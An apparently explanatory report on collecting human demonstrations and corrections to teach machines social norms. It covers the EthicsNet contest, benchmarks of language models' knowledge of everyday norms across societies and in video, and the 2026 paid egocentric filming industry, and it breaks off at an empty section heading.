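# Collecting human demonstrations and corrections to teach machines everyday social norms

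## Norms, demonstrations and corrections, and the first proposals to collect them

People follow many unwritten rules. They queue for coffee, lower their voices in a library and leave a stranger's bag alone. A machine that works among people, such as a robot on a hospital ward or an assistant on a phone, has to behave acceptably under the same rules, but no one has a full list to program into it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to teach these rules from records of how people behave and of people letting each other, or a machine, know that something was wrong.

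### Social norms

A social norm is an informal rule, shared by a group, about which behaviour is appropriate in a situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives the examples of how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. Some norms, such as which side of the road to drive on, also appear in law, but a norm can guide people without being written down.

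A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do. An injunctive norm is what people in a group think one ought to do, and they disapprove when someone breaches it. In the quiet carriage of a train, most passengers make no phone calls, which an observer could establish by counting. Most also think that one ought not to make calls there, and they glare or point at the sign when somebody does. The two kinds of norm usually go together, but either can exist without the other. On a late train full of football supporters, half the carriage may be on the phone while the other half resents it. On an ordinary morning, nearly everyone looks at a screen, yet nobody would object to a passenger who looked out of the window.

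Some researchers count something as a norm only when it has both an injunctive and a descriptive side. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community demand this of each other and also do it. Queuing for coffee is a norm by this definition. Putting milk in coffee is not, because although many people do it, no one demands it. The paper's notation for a norm is N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩. In the train example, S is the community of passengers, C the quiet carriage and A the phone call. D_f is the direction and force of the demand, which in one version of the scale runs from −1 (the strongest prohibition) through 0 (merely permitted) to +1 (the strongest prescription). P is the extent to which people comply. D_f represents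 the injunctive side and P the descriptive side, so researchers who record only conduct have to guess D_f.

Norms also depend heavily on context. Malle and colleagues showed 80 online participants pictures of eight scenes, including a library, a beach and a boardroom, and gave them up to a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or "not allowed to do here". The researchers kept the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. People with a minute to type probably list what is distinctive about a place and leave out general rules, such as not shoving others, so these figures may overstate how much norms differ between scenes. Even so, good conduct in one setting is a poor guide to much of what people expect in another, so anyone collecting examples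 will need to cover many settings.

When conduct and attitude conflict, a learner has to weigh one against the other. Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, let young children see both what most of a group did with an unfamiliar apparatus and how the group reacted emotionally to the behaviour. When the two conflicted, the group's actions influenced the children more than its reactions did. A machine that learns only from footage of conduct cannot weigh the two, because it has no data on attitudes.

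### Demonstrations and corrections

A demonstration is a record of a person's behaviour used as an example to learn from, such as a video of a passenger walking out to the vestibule before answering a ringing phone. A correction is a signal that a particular act was wrong or should have been different. People give corrections by word, gesture, intervention or rating, as when a passenger taps the "quiet" sign, or someone switches off a robot vacuum cleaner during a phone call or scores a chatbot's reply one out of five. Demonstrations mostly carry information about descriptive norms, and corrections about injunctive ones. A collector needs both because the same behaviour can be consistent with many different rules.

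Imitation learning, the most direct use of demonstrations, trains a system to choose the actions that people chose in the same situations. The developer collects many pairs, each made up of a situation, such as what a camera saw, and the action the person then took. The system predicts the action from the situation, and the training procedure compares the prediction with what the person did and adjusts the system to make the right prediction more likely next time. After training on enough footage of train journeys, the system will head for the vestibule when a phone rings, without needing to know why people do so. It also copies any bad manners in the footage. If half of the people on film answer their phones in their seats, a system that imitates them accurately will do so about half of the time. The results therefore depend on whose behaviour the developer has recorded and how much of it,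 which is one reason for the later efforts to film daily life on a large scale.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for a reward that would make it sensible. A reward is a score for how well the system is doing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes the reward, and the system tries out actions and keeps to those that raise it, but nobody knows how to write such a score for manners. The inverse method infers one from what people do. If a passenger gives up a warm seat to take a call beside the toilets, one explanation is a reward that treats disturbing thirty people as worse than losing the seat. The system can then use that reward to plan its own actions, including in places that no demonstration covered, such as a waiting room where someone is asleep.

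The method has limits for learning norms. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a paper on what a machine would need to represent and learn norms, notes that without additions the method cannot distinguish actions that benefit the person acting from those that benefit the community. It cannot distinguish rules for everyone from rules for some either, so a system that watched a classroom would conclude that the teacher was breaking the norms. The system also learns how to behave without learning an explicit rule, so it cannot explain itself or notice that two rules conflict.

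### The EthicsNet Guardians' Challenge

EthicsNet, a small non-profit whose founding chair was the engineer Nell Watson, made an early attempt to gather examples of good conduct into one public dataset. In a press release of 27 June 2018, it announced a contest for ideas on how to build such a dataset (EthicsNet, 2018). Watson said that machines could learn to be kind the way well-raised children do, but that people needed a "storybook" to teach them from.

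EthicsNet was modelled on ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs that had helped to transform machine vision. ImageNet gave researchers training data and a common test for comparing their programs, and EthicsNet wanted to provide both for machine ethics, the field that tries to build social and moral expectations into machines. In an interview that August, Irish Tech News' *Nell Watson on Artificial and Ethical Intelligence*, Watson argued that many of the algorithms behind recent progress dated from the 1980s and had become usable only once there was data to train them. If so, machine ethics lacked data more than theory. EthicsNet's contest page, *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, states that "without a dataset, all discussion of this space remains purely academic."

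The comparison with ImageNet is weak in one respect. A photograph of a dog gives a labeller enough to identify it as a dog in any country, but whether a phone call is rude depends on the train carriage, the hour and who else is there, and much of that may lie outside the frame.

EthicsNet had the modest aim of collecting examples good enough to bring machines to the level of "a well-raised young human child or friendly dog". The dataset was to consist mainly of prosocial behaviour, with some antisocial behaviour for contrast. The collection method was to capture people's basic intuitions and be quick and simple enough for many people to take part.

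Judges scored each entry out of 100. Viability, including whether a small non-profit could afford the plan, counted for 30 points. Innovativeness, quality of reasoning and practicality of implementation counted for 20 each, and attention to the needs of several cultures counted for 10. The contest ran for eight weeks and offered up to 10,000 dollars in total to at most five winners. Entrants had to write in English, and winning material was to be free for anyone to use. The contest page lists 176 teams, though only about 20 had submitted anything three days before the deadline.

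*Crowd Ethics*, an unsigned entry, applies the ImageNet model literally. It proposed taking free stock photographs of everyday life, showing each one to many people, and having them describe it in a sentence and mark it ethical or not. For example, a man washing dirty hands would be marked ethical, and a pedestrian crossing on a red light would not. Only pictures on which the crowd broadly agreed would enter the dataset. This method is cheap and fast, and it would have produced a benchmark. But a yes or no can't record degree, so stealing a wallet and scribbling on a bathroom wall get the same mark. The agreement rule also throws out the pictures on which groups differ, which a machine moving between groups would most need.

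Adam Bostock's *AI Ethics* (2018), which took fourth place, partly addressed this. Bostock wanted datasets that change over time and vary by country or community, and personal datasets that could override parts of the general consensus, subject to core safeguards. People would try out any new dataset in a simulation before a machine adopted it.

### Worley's proposal

On 2 September 2018, EthicsNet announced its winners. G. Gordon Worley, who had argued that an ImageNet-style dataset was the wrong form altogether, won first place.

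Worley began with how people learn norms. They act among other people, get a reaction, and adjust, so they learn as part of the situation rather than by studying labelled cases from the outside. Worley also drew on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that people's reasoning about right and wrong changes as they understand more of the world. A parent tells a small child always to hold hands when crossing the street and never to hit another child, leaving out exceptions, such as self-defence, that any adult would see. If machines develop in a similar way, the right lesson depends on what the learner can already understand, and a collection with fixed answers cannot adjust to that.

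The evidence for Worley's remaining premise, that learners of norms go looking for them, was an experiment by Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*. They tested 48 three-year-olds in the daycare centres of a German city. An adult took an object and a tool out of a bag, apparently surprised to find them, and did something arbitrary with them once, such as pushing the object forward with the flat end of a piece of wood. For some children, the adult first made eye contact and said "Look!". Others happened to see a stranger at the next table do it, either on purpose or by accident. Then a hand puppet that had been "asleep" throughout got much the same result with a different movement. The researchers counted it as protest when a child treated the adult's way as the standard by telling the puppet it was doing things wrong, showing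 it how, or telling on it to the experimenter.

The children inferred norms and enforced them on the puppet, although no adult had said or done anything to suggest a rule. In a second experiment, Schmidt and colleagues used junk from a rubbish bag to remove any hint that the objects had a proper use. The researchers left out three children who had never corrected or helped the puppet in a warm-up game, which tilted the sample somewhat towards children who were ready to step in. But every group had the same warm-up, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between deliberate and accidental actions. The tendency may start much earlier. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024) found that 11-month-olds' pupil responses indicated surprise when others disapproved of an individual who had behaved just as they had.

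Worley took the three-year-olds to show that the drive to find norms is strong, and that a learner with this drive can learn a lot from very little. But the children were also wrong, since there was no rule about pushing the object, and a child who invents a rule needs other people to correct the mistake. Worley assumed that the AI would have a comparable drive and treated building it as outside the proposal's scope, which is a large omission.

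On this view, EthicsNet should build a way of generating situations in which people and machines interact. Worley's example was a personal assistant like Siri or Alexa. Someone uses it to get things done, and how they treat the assistant along the way supplies demonstrations. When the assistant does something the person likes, or would rather it had done differently, EthicsNet lets the person record that. Giving feedback had to stay secondary to something the person already cared about. Worley contrasted this with reCAPTCHA, the test in which web users type out hard-to-read words to prove that they are human, where the labelling is the task itself.

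Worley acknowledged several difficulties. EthicsNet had no assistant of its own, so it would have to persuade leading AI companies to build its feedback channel into their products. The system would learn at the pace of human conversation, far slower than training on a stored file. People would need cues about how mature the system was, so that they knew whether to correct it as they would a child or an adult, and only experiments could show which cues worked. The partner companies would also have to reach users in many cultures, and those users would contradict each other. Worley called how to handle such conflicts an open question in ethics and did not propose an answer.

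The organisers wanted something that a volunteer community could make and publish, and that anyone could test against. Worley's scheme would not provide this, because two systems that learned from different users in different weeks would have no common test, and the records would sit inside companies' products, where a small non-profit has little influence. Its first place is surprising, given that the contest's scorecard allotted 30 points to viability and affordability.

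The case against fixed data rests on an analogy, that machines will learn norms as children and animals do because every known learner does. That was a reasonable bet in 2018, but it has not held up well in its strong form, since language models have learned a good deal about norms from stored text, without a body or a childhood. The case for feedback during use does not need the analogy, and *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* partly supports Worley there, arguing that a robot among people is surrounded by potential teachers and that observation alone would not make it competent. But the paper also warns against letting machines learn what is acceptable by trial and error among people. A learner that depends on disapproval picks up a prohibition only after somebody has broken it, and in communities where people behave well it will see little disapproval to learn from.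 An assistant that reads a message aloud at a bad moment does little harm, but a nursing robot that learns the same way could do a lot.

The paper's remedy is to give the machine a set of known norms at the start and let it revise them through instruction, observation and reactions. Malle and colleagues turned this into a procedure. Researchers first survey a community to build a Starting Norm Base. A program then plays a game with human users in which it proposes a sequence of actions for a given context and the users comment on them. The training moves next to virtual reality and only then to a physical robot, so most early mistakes happen where they do no harm. The plan keeps a fixed collection as the starting point and uses Worley's feedback to improve it.

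EthicsNet kept to its plan for a dataset. In GOTO's *Machine Ethics, Artificial Intelligence & Humanity with Nell Watson & Priyanka Vergadia* (2021), an interview recorded when speakers could still meet in person, Watson was still describing an effort to collect examples of prosocial behaviour from different cultures. The non-profit later released a browser extension for teaching machines one's "individual and cultural behavioral preferences". This is a little closer to Worley's idea, since it works inside something people already use and needs no deal with an AI company. But the store listing for EthicsNet shows four users and a last update in April 2022, and the organisation appears never to have released the dataset it set out to build. Watson has since worked on an approach that needs no examples from users. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues,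 2025) describes a program that checks an AI agent's plans against written rule sets, which users choose and set to a strictness between 1 and 5.

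## What language models already know about norms and what still has to be collected

Before filming anything, a team has to find out which norms a large language model has already learned from text. This step saves a collection project the most money. A large language model is a program trained to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, which includes many descriptions of people behaving well and badly. If a model already classifies taking a phone call in a library as inappropriate, a team gains little by filming a hundred people following that norm. Researchers have measured what models learn from text for several kinds of norm, with very different results.

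### Everyday norms in the United States

Models do best on common behaviour in familiar American settings. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, reading and flirting, with 15 situations, such as a church, a bus and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In the study, 555 people in the United States each scored 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings. These ratings measure injunctive norms, not descriptive ones. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average American rating of each scenario five times, and averaged its answers.

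GPT-4.5 came closer to the group averages than any of the 555 participants. Its average error was 0.68 points, and its estimates explained 89% of the variation between scenarios. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, but when the researchers rounded the model's estimates too, it still came closer than 553 of them. With the same rounding, three models from later in 2025 also came closer than most participants: Claude Sonnet 4 came closer than 96.0%, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro than 98.7%. GPT-5 had a larger average error than the older GPT-4.5, so a team should test the model it intends to use rather than assume that a newer one is better.

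However, the models predicted an average, while the people gave their own ratings. Haggstrom (2025) explains in *LLM knowledge of social norms* that good performance here means deviating as little as possible from the average human judgement. Suppose 40 people rate a phone call on a bus, and half of them give it a 3 and half a 7. A model that answers 5, the average, has no error, while every person in the group is off by two points, including anyone who knew exactly how the group would split.

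Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate how appropriate a behavior is are mostly reporting a shared standard and only partly expressing a preference, so each rating is itself an estimate of the standard. This is plausible for fighting in church, but much less so for anything a community disagrees about. They also identify a fairer test, which is to have people predict the average rating too.

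A team building a dataset would not rely on one person's opinion, so knowing how many people it would have to ask to match the model is more useful than knowing whether the model beats individuals. The survey averages had a median standard error of 0.32 with about 40 raters, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about two points. By a rough calculation, the average of six people's ratings would be about as far off as GPT-4.5 was. The model is therefore a free substitute for a very small survey, but a survey of 40 people is still more accurate.

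In one of the largest errors, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, probably because they thought of hymn books and scripture. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, while people rated it 7.72. All four models rated kissing at the movies about 1.5 to 3 points too high and mumbling at the movies about 2 to 3 points too low, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Some of these mistakes seem to come more from misreading the phrase than from not knowing the norm, and a fuller description of the scene might have prevented them. The models also tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios (their errors correlated at .29 to .60), so a second model is a poor check on the first.

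### Differences between societies

Doing well on American norms does not extend to other societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating of 150 scenarios in each of 90 societies, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. They compared these estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in those societies.

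They used two measures of how well the models captured the differences. The size ratio divides the spread of a model's estimates across societies by the spread of the survey averages, so a value below 1 means the model makes societies look too similar. The correlation shows whether the model puts the societies in the right order, from least to most accepting of the behaviour. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match apart from scale). A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as an invented example with three societies shows.

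| Ratings of eating on a bus | Society A | Society B | Society C | Size ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1 | 0 | +1 | | |
| Right order, differences too small | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Right differences, order reversed | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Differences too small, order partly wrong | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The real models had both faults. Their size ratios averaged 0.43 to 0.49, so they estimated differences between societies at less than half the measured size. Their correlations across societies averaged only .23 to .33. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised these to .26 to .40, which is still weak. But within a single society, the models' estimates correlated with the survey across scenarios at .83 to .87. A model can mostly identify which behaviours people in Turkey accept, but it is bad at predicting whether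 they accept a given behaviour more than people in Brazil do. A team that tests its model in only one country could easily miss this weakness.

Eriksson and colleagues also repeated the comparison with individuals. On average across the societies, the models came closer to the society's mean rating than 46% to 82% of respondents did, depending on the model. In each model's worst society, the figure was between 2% and 17%. GPT-5, which had come closer than nearly all the Americans in the earlier study, came closer than 55% of respondents in this one. The drop may partly be due to how the models used the scale, since they spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did.

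The models were better on some behaviours than on others. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but .12 for using a mobile phone, .11 for reading the newspaper and .07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues found that accuracy was higher for behaviours where more people saw vulgarity as the main problem. They suggest that people write more explicitly about differences in norms for these behaviours. The study covered only 15 behaviours, so this finding is provisional. If it holds, the norms most in need of collecting are those for mundane behaviours, which people rarely write down.

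Prompting in the local language helped modestly. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it raised the correlations by .04 to .12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in the size of differences between societies, but some of the added variation was in the wrong direction. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. An assistant with no information about where it is will probably fall back on something like its model's idea of American manners.

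The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed. The researchers had them estimate norms for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the estimated changes with those between two surveys taken about twenty years apart. The models got the direction of change right for 46% to 65% of scenarios. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have been right for 56%.

The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its match with the student respondents, so the high share of students is unlikely to explain the poor results. The models tested are now at least a generation old, and anyone planning a collection should rerun the comparison on a current one.

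Models also learn less from text about how people react to a broken norm than about what counts as breaking one. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compares human and model judgements of how observers ought to respond when somebody breaks a norm, and reports that models chose gossip and verbal confrontation far too often and underestimated the reparative responses that real communities produce. One plausible reason is that open arguments make better stories than quiet disapproval. A model with this bias would be a poor source of invented corrections, because it would have people telling each other off when in fact they let the matter drop.

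### Norms that have to be seen or timed

In the studies so far, somebody had already put the situation into words for the model, and the same is true of the older collections of norms. Social Chemistry 101 is a large set of everyday rules of thumb, with judgements of how acceptable or legal the behaviour is. According to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), the material in Social Chemistry 101 comes from two Reddit forums (one for confessions and one where users ask whether they were in the wrong), a corpus of short everyday stories, and the advice column Dear Abby. For 400 of the rules, 50 people each gave a judgement. NormBank (Ziems and colleagues, 2023) adds sets of contrasting situations in which changing a detail changes what is acceptable.

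These collections were valuable when models knew little about norms, but another one about common American situations would now mostly duplicate what a good model can already produce. *NoRA* (2026) also objects that a written norm collection does not require a model to pick out the relevant facts from first-person video and connect them to a choice of action. Collections drawn from advice columns such as Dear Abby are also likely to miss norms that people don't write in about, such as how far to stand from a stranger at a cash machine.

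Language models can be only slightly less accurate at judging simple norms in pictures than in text. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on only five norms and found that it was right in 98.75% of written cases and 92.5% of pictures.

Models did much worse on harder scenes. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 clips of egocentric video, which is filmed by a camera worn by the person acting. Each question asks for the most appropriate of several actions the wearer could take next and the best reason for it. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the wish to help conflicts with the need to stay safe. The best answer is to get to dry ground first. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the reason right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people.

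Rezaei and colleagues examined model answers to 100 of the questions. Fewer than a quarter of the errors came from misperceiving the scene, and more than 70% came from poor reasoning about norms, such as ranking two conflicting norms wrongly. The models still needed the video. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell to 22.1%, slightly below the score for always choosing the same option, and the best result from a written description of the scene was 41.5%.

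The gap between models and people is probably wider on this test than in ordinary life. Rezaei and colleagues used language models to discard questions that could be answered without the video, and had two people validate each remaining question, so they kept questions that were hard for models and clear to people. All the annotators were American. The models saw one frame per second and heard no sound, so the test could not measure whether they understood tone of voice or a well-judged pause.

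*EgoGapBench* (2026) tested models on 543 of these questions. When it added an option describing an action visible in the clip, models often chose that option and their accuracy fell. Adding an unrelated action had no such effect. The models apparently confused what someone in the scene was doing with what the wearer should do. More footage of people behaving normally might not fix this, and might make it worse unless someone also labels what was appropriate.

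Those scores are from 2025, and newer models are much stronger. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has models control a simulated household robot that sees through a camera, hears the residents, remembers earlier days, and can speak, fetch things and operate devices. The test has 750 scored episodes over six simulated weeks. In one, a man preparing a surprise wedding slideshow has asked the robot to keep it secret, and his fiancée asks about it. The robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5% of all episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 82.0%. GPT-4o, which had scored 39.8% on the egocentric clips, passed 24.3%. The two tests pose different tasks, but the gap between GPT-4o and the current leaders suggests that the 2025 scores are badly out of date.

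The models' remaining failures in LUDIUS mostly involved several people at once. Across the best model from each of six developers, average pass rates were 63.4% to 67.8% for judging what to share with whom, keeping track of what each person knows or believes, and settling conflicting requests. The average for recalling a resident's preferences was 87.4%.

House rules were easier. In a typical episode, nobody may use speakers after 10 p.m., but the television may run muted with captions. A resident asks for the news at 11:10 p.m., and the robot passes if it turns on the television with captions and no sound. To check that models were following the stated rules and not their default behavior, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for example by having the robot serve children before elders. Seven models had passed these episodes a combined 57 times under the original rules,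 and they passed in 56 of those 57 cases under the reversed rules.

Two other tests support this. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether a model can work out a community's norm and complete a task without breaking it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 90.7% of the time once the researchers told it the norm, and the best human result was 88.0%. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) tested whether models could tell which object a person meant when the answer depended on a social norm. The models were inconsistent unless the prompt stated the norm. Much of what looks like a lack of skill is therefore a lack of information, which a sentence can supply with far less effort than a recording.

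LUDIUS is of little use for studying timing. The robot and the residents take turns, the robot gets separate images instead of continuous video, and the simulator leaves out real-time movement. An episode can test whether the robot stays out of a conversation when two people pause for three seconds, but not whether it would speak half a second too early. *RobotEQ* (2026) has more than 22,000 human annotations and finds that models still perform worse than people, but it uses only still images. *AIRIS* (2026) uses streaming first-person video, which is closer to what a test of timing needs.

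### A gap test

These results suggest a test that a small team could run in a few weeks. Suppose the team wants a robot to carry meals around a hospital ward in Porto.

1. List about ten behaviours and ten situations the robot will meet, and combine them into 100 scenarios. Describe each one fully, so that nobody has to guess what "reading in church" means.
2. Collect about 40 ratings of each scenario from patients, visitors and staff. If each person rates 50 scenarios, this takes 80 people. Ask them also to predict the average rating, so that they and the model do the same task.
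3. Have the model estimate the averages several times, with the place named, in English and in Portuguese. Repeat the survey and the estimates for a ward somewhere else, and check whether the model gets the differences right.
4. Split the raters at random into two halves and see how far their averages differ. Where the model misses by clearly more than that, state the norm in a sentence and ask what the robot should do. If the answer is now right, write the norm into the robot's instructions and record nothing.
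5. Show the model pictures or short clips of the situations that remain, then give it written descriptions of the same scenes. If only the descriptions work, the model cannot pick out what matters by sight, and labelled footage may help.

Before counting a model's failure as a gap in its knowledge of norms, the team should check that the model was able to carry out what it chose to do. In LUDIUS, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the three main households rose from 46.2% to 79.5% with no new training after Kim and colleagues gave it clearer tools, a searchable memory and better instructions. Before these changes, it had often written the robot's reply as text without using the command that makes the robot speak.

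A survey is usually enough to learn local norms, such as whether visitors in Porto may sit on the bed. Recording is worthwhile when people seem to act differently from how they rate behavior, because a survey of what is appropriate cannot reveal the descriptive norm, which is what people actually do. The team should also repeat the survey every few years because models tracked change poorly.

Household-specific norms need even less data collection. Residents can tell the machine their rules, and current models follow stated rules well. But some rules are so familiar that nobody thinks to mention them, such as whose chair is by the window. These tend to come out when somebody breaks one, so they should be collected from corrections.

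The case for demonstrations is stronger for bodily norms. Most people couldn't say how many centimetres they leave between themselves and a patient's bed, or how they angle a cup when handing it over, even though they do both all day. A written rule like "keep a respectful distance" doesn't specify how far away a robot should stay. Recordings that include position and movement can show what distance people keep and how it changes when the patient is asleep or in pain.

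Norms about timing, such as when to interrupt a nurse, are the most likely to justify new recordings, though mainly because existing tests barely measure them. That gap alone doesn't justify commissioning a thousand hours of video, but a team could run a pilot with fifty short clips with sound. Half would end just before someone speaks up, and half at a moment when the person kept waiting. For each clip, the team would ask the model and a group of people who know the ward whether to speak now or wait. If the model's answers match those people's answers about as often as their answers match each other's, the team can cancel the rest of the filming.

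## Recording people's everyday behaviour as demonstrations

Once a team has found norms worth recording, it can film people's own behaviour, or it can have people steer a robot and record what the robot does. Footage shows what people do, whereas the robot recordings show what the driver thinks a robot should do, in movements the robot can repeat. Filming people costs much less, and companies did it on an enormous scale in 2026, though for reasons that had little to do with social norms.

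### Worn cameras

Egocentric video needs little equipment. Yi (易, 2026) reports in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* that sewing workers in one Chinese garment factory wear a small camera on a headband. Memories.ai, a San Francisco company that sells first-person video, makes a camera weighing under 45 grams that attaches by magnet to a mount on the head, chest or wrist, according to Shao (2026) in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*. *AoE* (2026) records with an ordinary phone hanging from the wearer's neck. *EgoDex* (2025) used a more expensive device, Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks every joint of both hands in three dimensions while it films.

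The simplest devices record only video. Others add sound, head movement and the wearer's gaze direction. Distance is harder to record because a single ordinary camera does not measure how far away somebody is. Memories.ai pairs two of its cameras to help estimate depth, and a team interested in personal space would need something similar.

In China, an hour of data recorded without a robot sells for about 100 to 300 yuan (roughly 14 to 43 dollars), according to Yi. An hour of data from a robot steered by a person sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan.

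Worn cameras are good at recording the order and timing of actions. The footage shows that a visitor knocked and waited two seconds before opening the door, or stood back until a nurse had finished counting pills. It does not show the wearer's face, so it misses an apologetic smile. Many norms are prohibitions, and the footage also reveals little about whether people are following these, because following them means not doing something. For example, a passenger who wants to make a call in the quiet carriage but decides against it produces the same footage as a passenger with nobody to call.

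When everyone in a group wears a camera, they can record the faces that each wearer's own camera misses. For *EgoLife*, six people lived together for a week while preparing an Earth Day celebration. Each wore camera glasses for about eight hours a day, and 15 more cameras filmed the group. When one housemate interrupts another, the recordings can show the interruption from both people's viewpoints, along with the reaction. This is much more useful for collecting examples of social norms than footage of one person working alone. But the roughly 300 hours of recordings come from a single household, and people willing to live with 15 cameras for a week may not be typical.

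### The paid filming of 2026

Commercial collections are thousands of times larger. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, pays people to film themselves doing everyday tasks and upload the videos to its app, Index. Figure's *Introducing Index* reported 264,000 downloads in 108 countries and more than 16 million uploaded videos after four months. Users were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. According to Yi, the app had passed 1.26 million downloads and 37.5 million videos by October 2026.

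The Chinese online retailer JD announced in April 2026 that it would collect 10 million hours of people's real activities within two years. Up to 600,000 people would take part, which averages less than 17 hours each if all of them do. JD designed its own head camera, and its centre in the city of Suqian has room for nearly 10,000 people to work at once, according to Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots*. At the rate Figure reported, Index would reach JD's target in under eight months. Memories.ai recorded more than a million hours in a single month and wants 10 million by March 2027. Another filming company, Maxinsights, increased its annualised revenue from 1 million to 250 million dollars within a year, according to TMTPost's *对话Maxinsights*.

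Most of this footage is meant to teach robots to use their hands, and the buyers in these examples do not appear to be paying for demonstrations of politeness. EgoDex has 829 hours of people at tables doing 194 tasks such as tying shoelaces and folding laundry. A reporter who worked as a collector wrote that the cameras and sensors are there to capture which object a person picks up first, in what posture, where they grip it and how hard (TMTPost's *我每天做8小时家务，给机器人当燃料*). Memories.ai's customers ask for footage from the wrist because a camera on the head can miss the moment when a hand touches an object.

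The footage still contains some norms by accident. Index users film themselves serving guests in a café, clearing restaurant tables and working in offices. Somebody clearing a table has to judge whether a guest has finished eating. The app also lets people book a contributor to do their chores. Anyone who cleans a stranger's kitchen has to decide what to move, what to ask about and what to leave alone. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes an earlier project that filmed people going about their business in real homes. Figure trained a robot on this video alone, and the robot learned to walk through cluttered rooms on spoken command. Where two people were at home, such video would also show how they get past each other in a corridor.

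The companies' processing probably removes much of this. Figure discards clips that are too similar to ones it already has, then rebalances the rest so that no task dominates. This makes sense for hand skills, since the thousandth towel clip adds little to the first 999, but for descriptive norms it erases how common each behaviour was. Suppose 95 out of 100 café workers wait until a guest has put down the fork, and five do not. After processing, the collection might contain five clips of each, and a robot trained on it would learn that the two behaviours are equally common.

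Contributors have reasons to cut social moments too. Yi found that one Chinese platform pays only for footage that passes review, and that reviewers can reject a clip because the task is incomplete. A worker who breaks off to hold the door for a neighbour therefore risks losing the fee. The app in *AoE* has an editor for trimming "irrelevant or sensitive frames", which could include most small talk. A team that hopes to reuse commercial footage should ask for the raw uploads, before anyone has trimmed them or removed duplicates.

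A team using recorded demonstrations should also ask where they were filmed. In *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026), robot makers complained to Yicai Global that purpose-built collection sites lack the atmosphere and complexity of real workplaces. This matters even more for norms, because nobody lives in a mock kitchen and so it has no house rules to record.

### People carrying a robot's sensors

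Some researchers have people carry the sensors that a robot would use. An early example is MuSoHu, a dataset that Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues presented in *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (2023). They fitted a helmet with a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, a depth camera, a 360-degree camera, a motion sensor and microphones. Thirteen people wore it on walks through public places, producing about 300 recordings that cover 20 hours and 100 kilometres.

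The lidar records distances that an ordinary camera doesn't, such as how much room the walker gave a couple in conversation or how far behind a slow pedestrian they stayed before overtaking. This makes it well suited to norms about how people position themselves around others. The method needs no robot, only a person wearing the helmet on a walk they would have taken anyway.

But the walker has a human body and can turn sideways to slip through a gap, catch someone's eye or murmur "sorry", none of which a wheeled robot can do in the same way. The sensors are also at head height and turn whenever the wearer looks at something, while a small robot would see the street from knee level. And the pedestrians in the recordings are making way for a person in an odd helmet, so they might give a machine more or less room.

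Companies use a similar method to record hand movements. TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* explains that collectors do chores with a handheld gripper built like a robot's, so that the device records movements a robot could make. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* describes people doing such work in factories, supermarkets and homes. The gripper records how a collector picks up a carton of eggs in a shop, but it would take another sensor to record that the collector let an older customer reach the shelf first.

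### Steering a robot through a crowd

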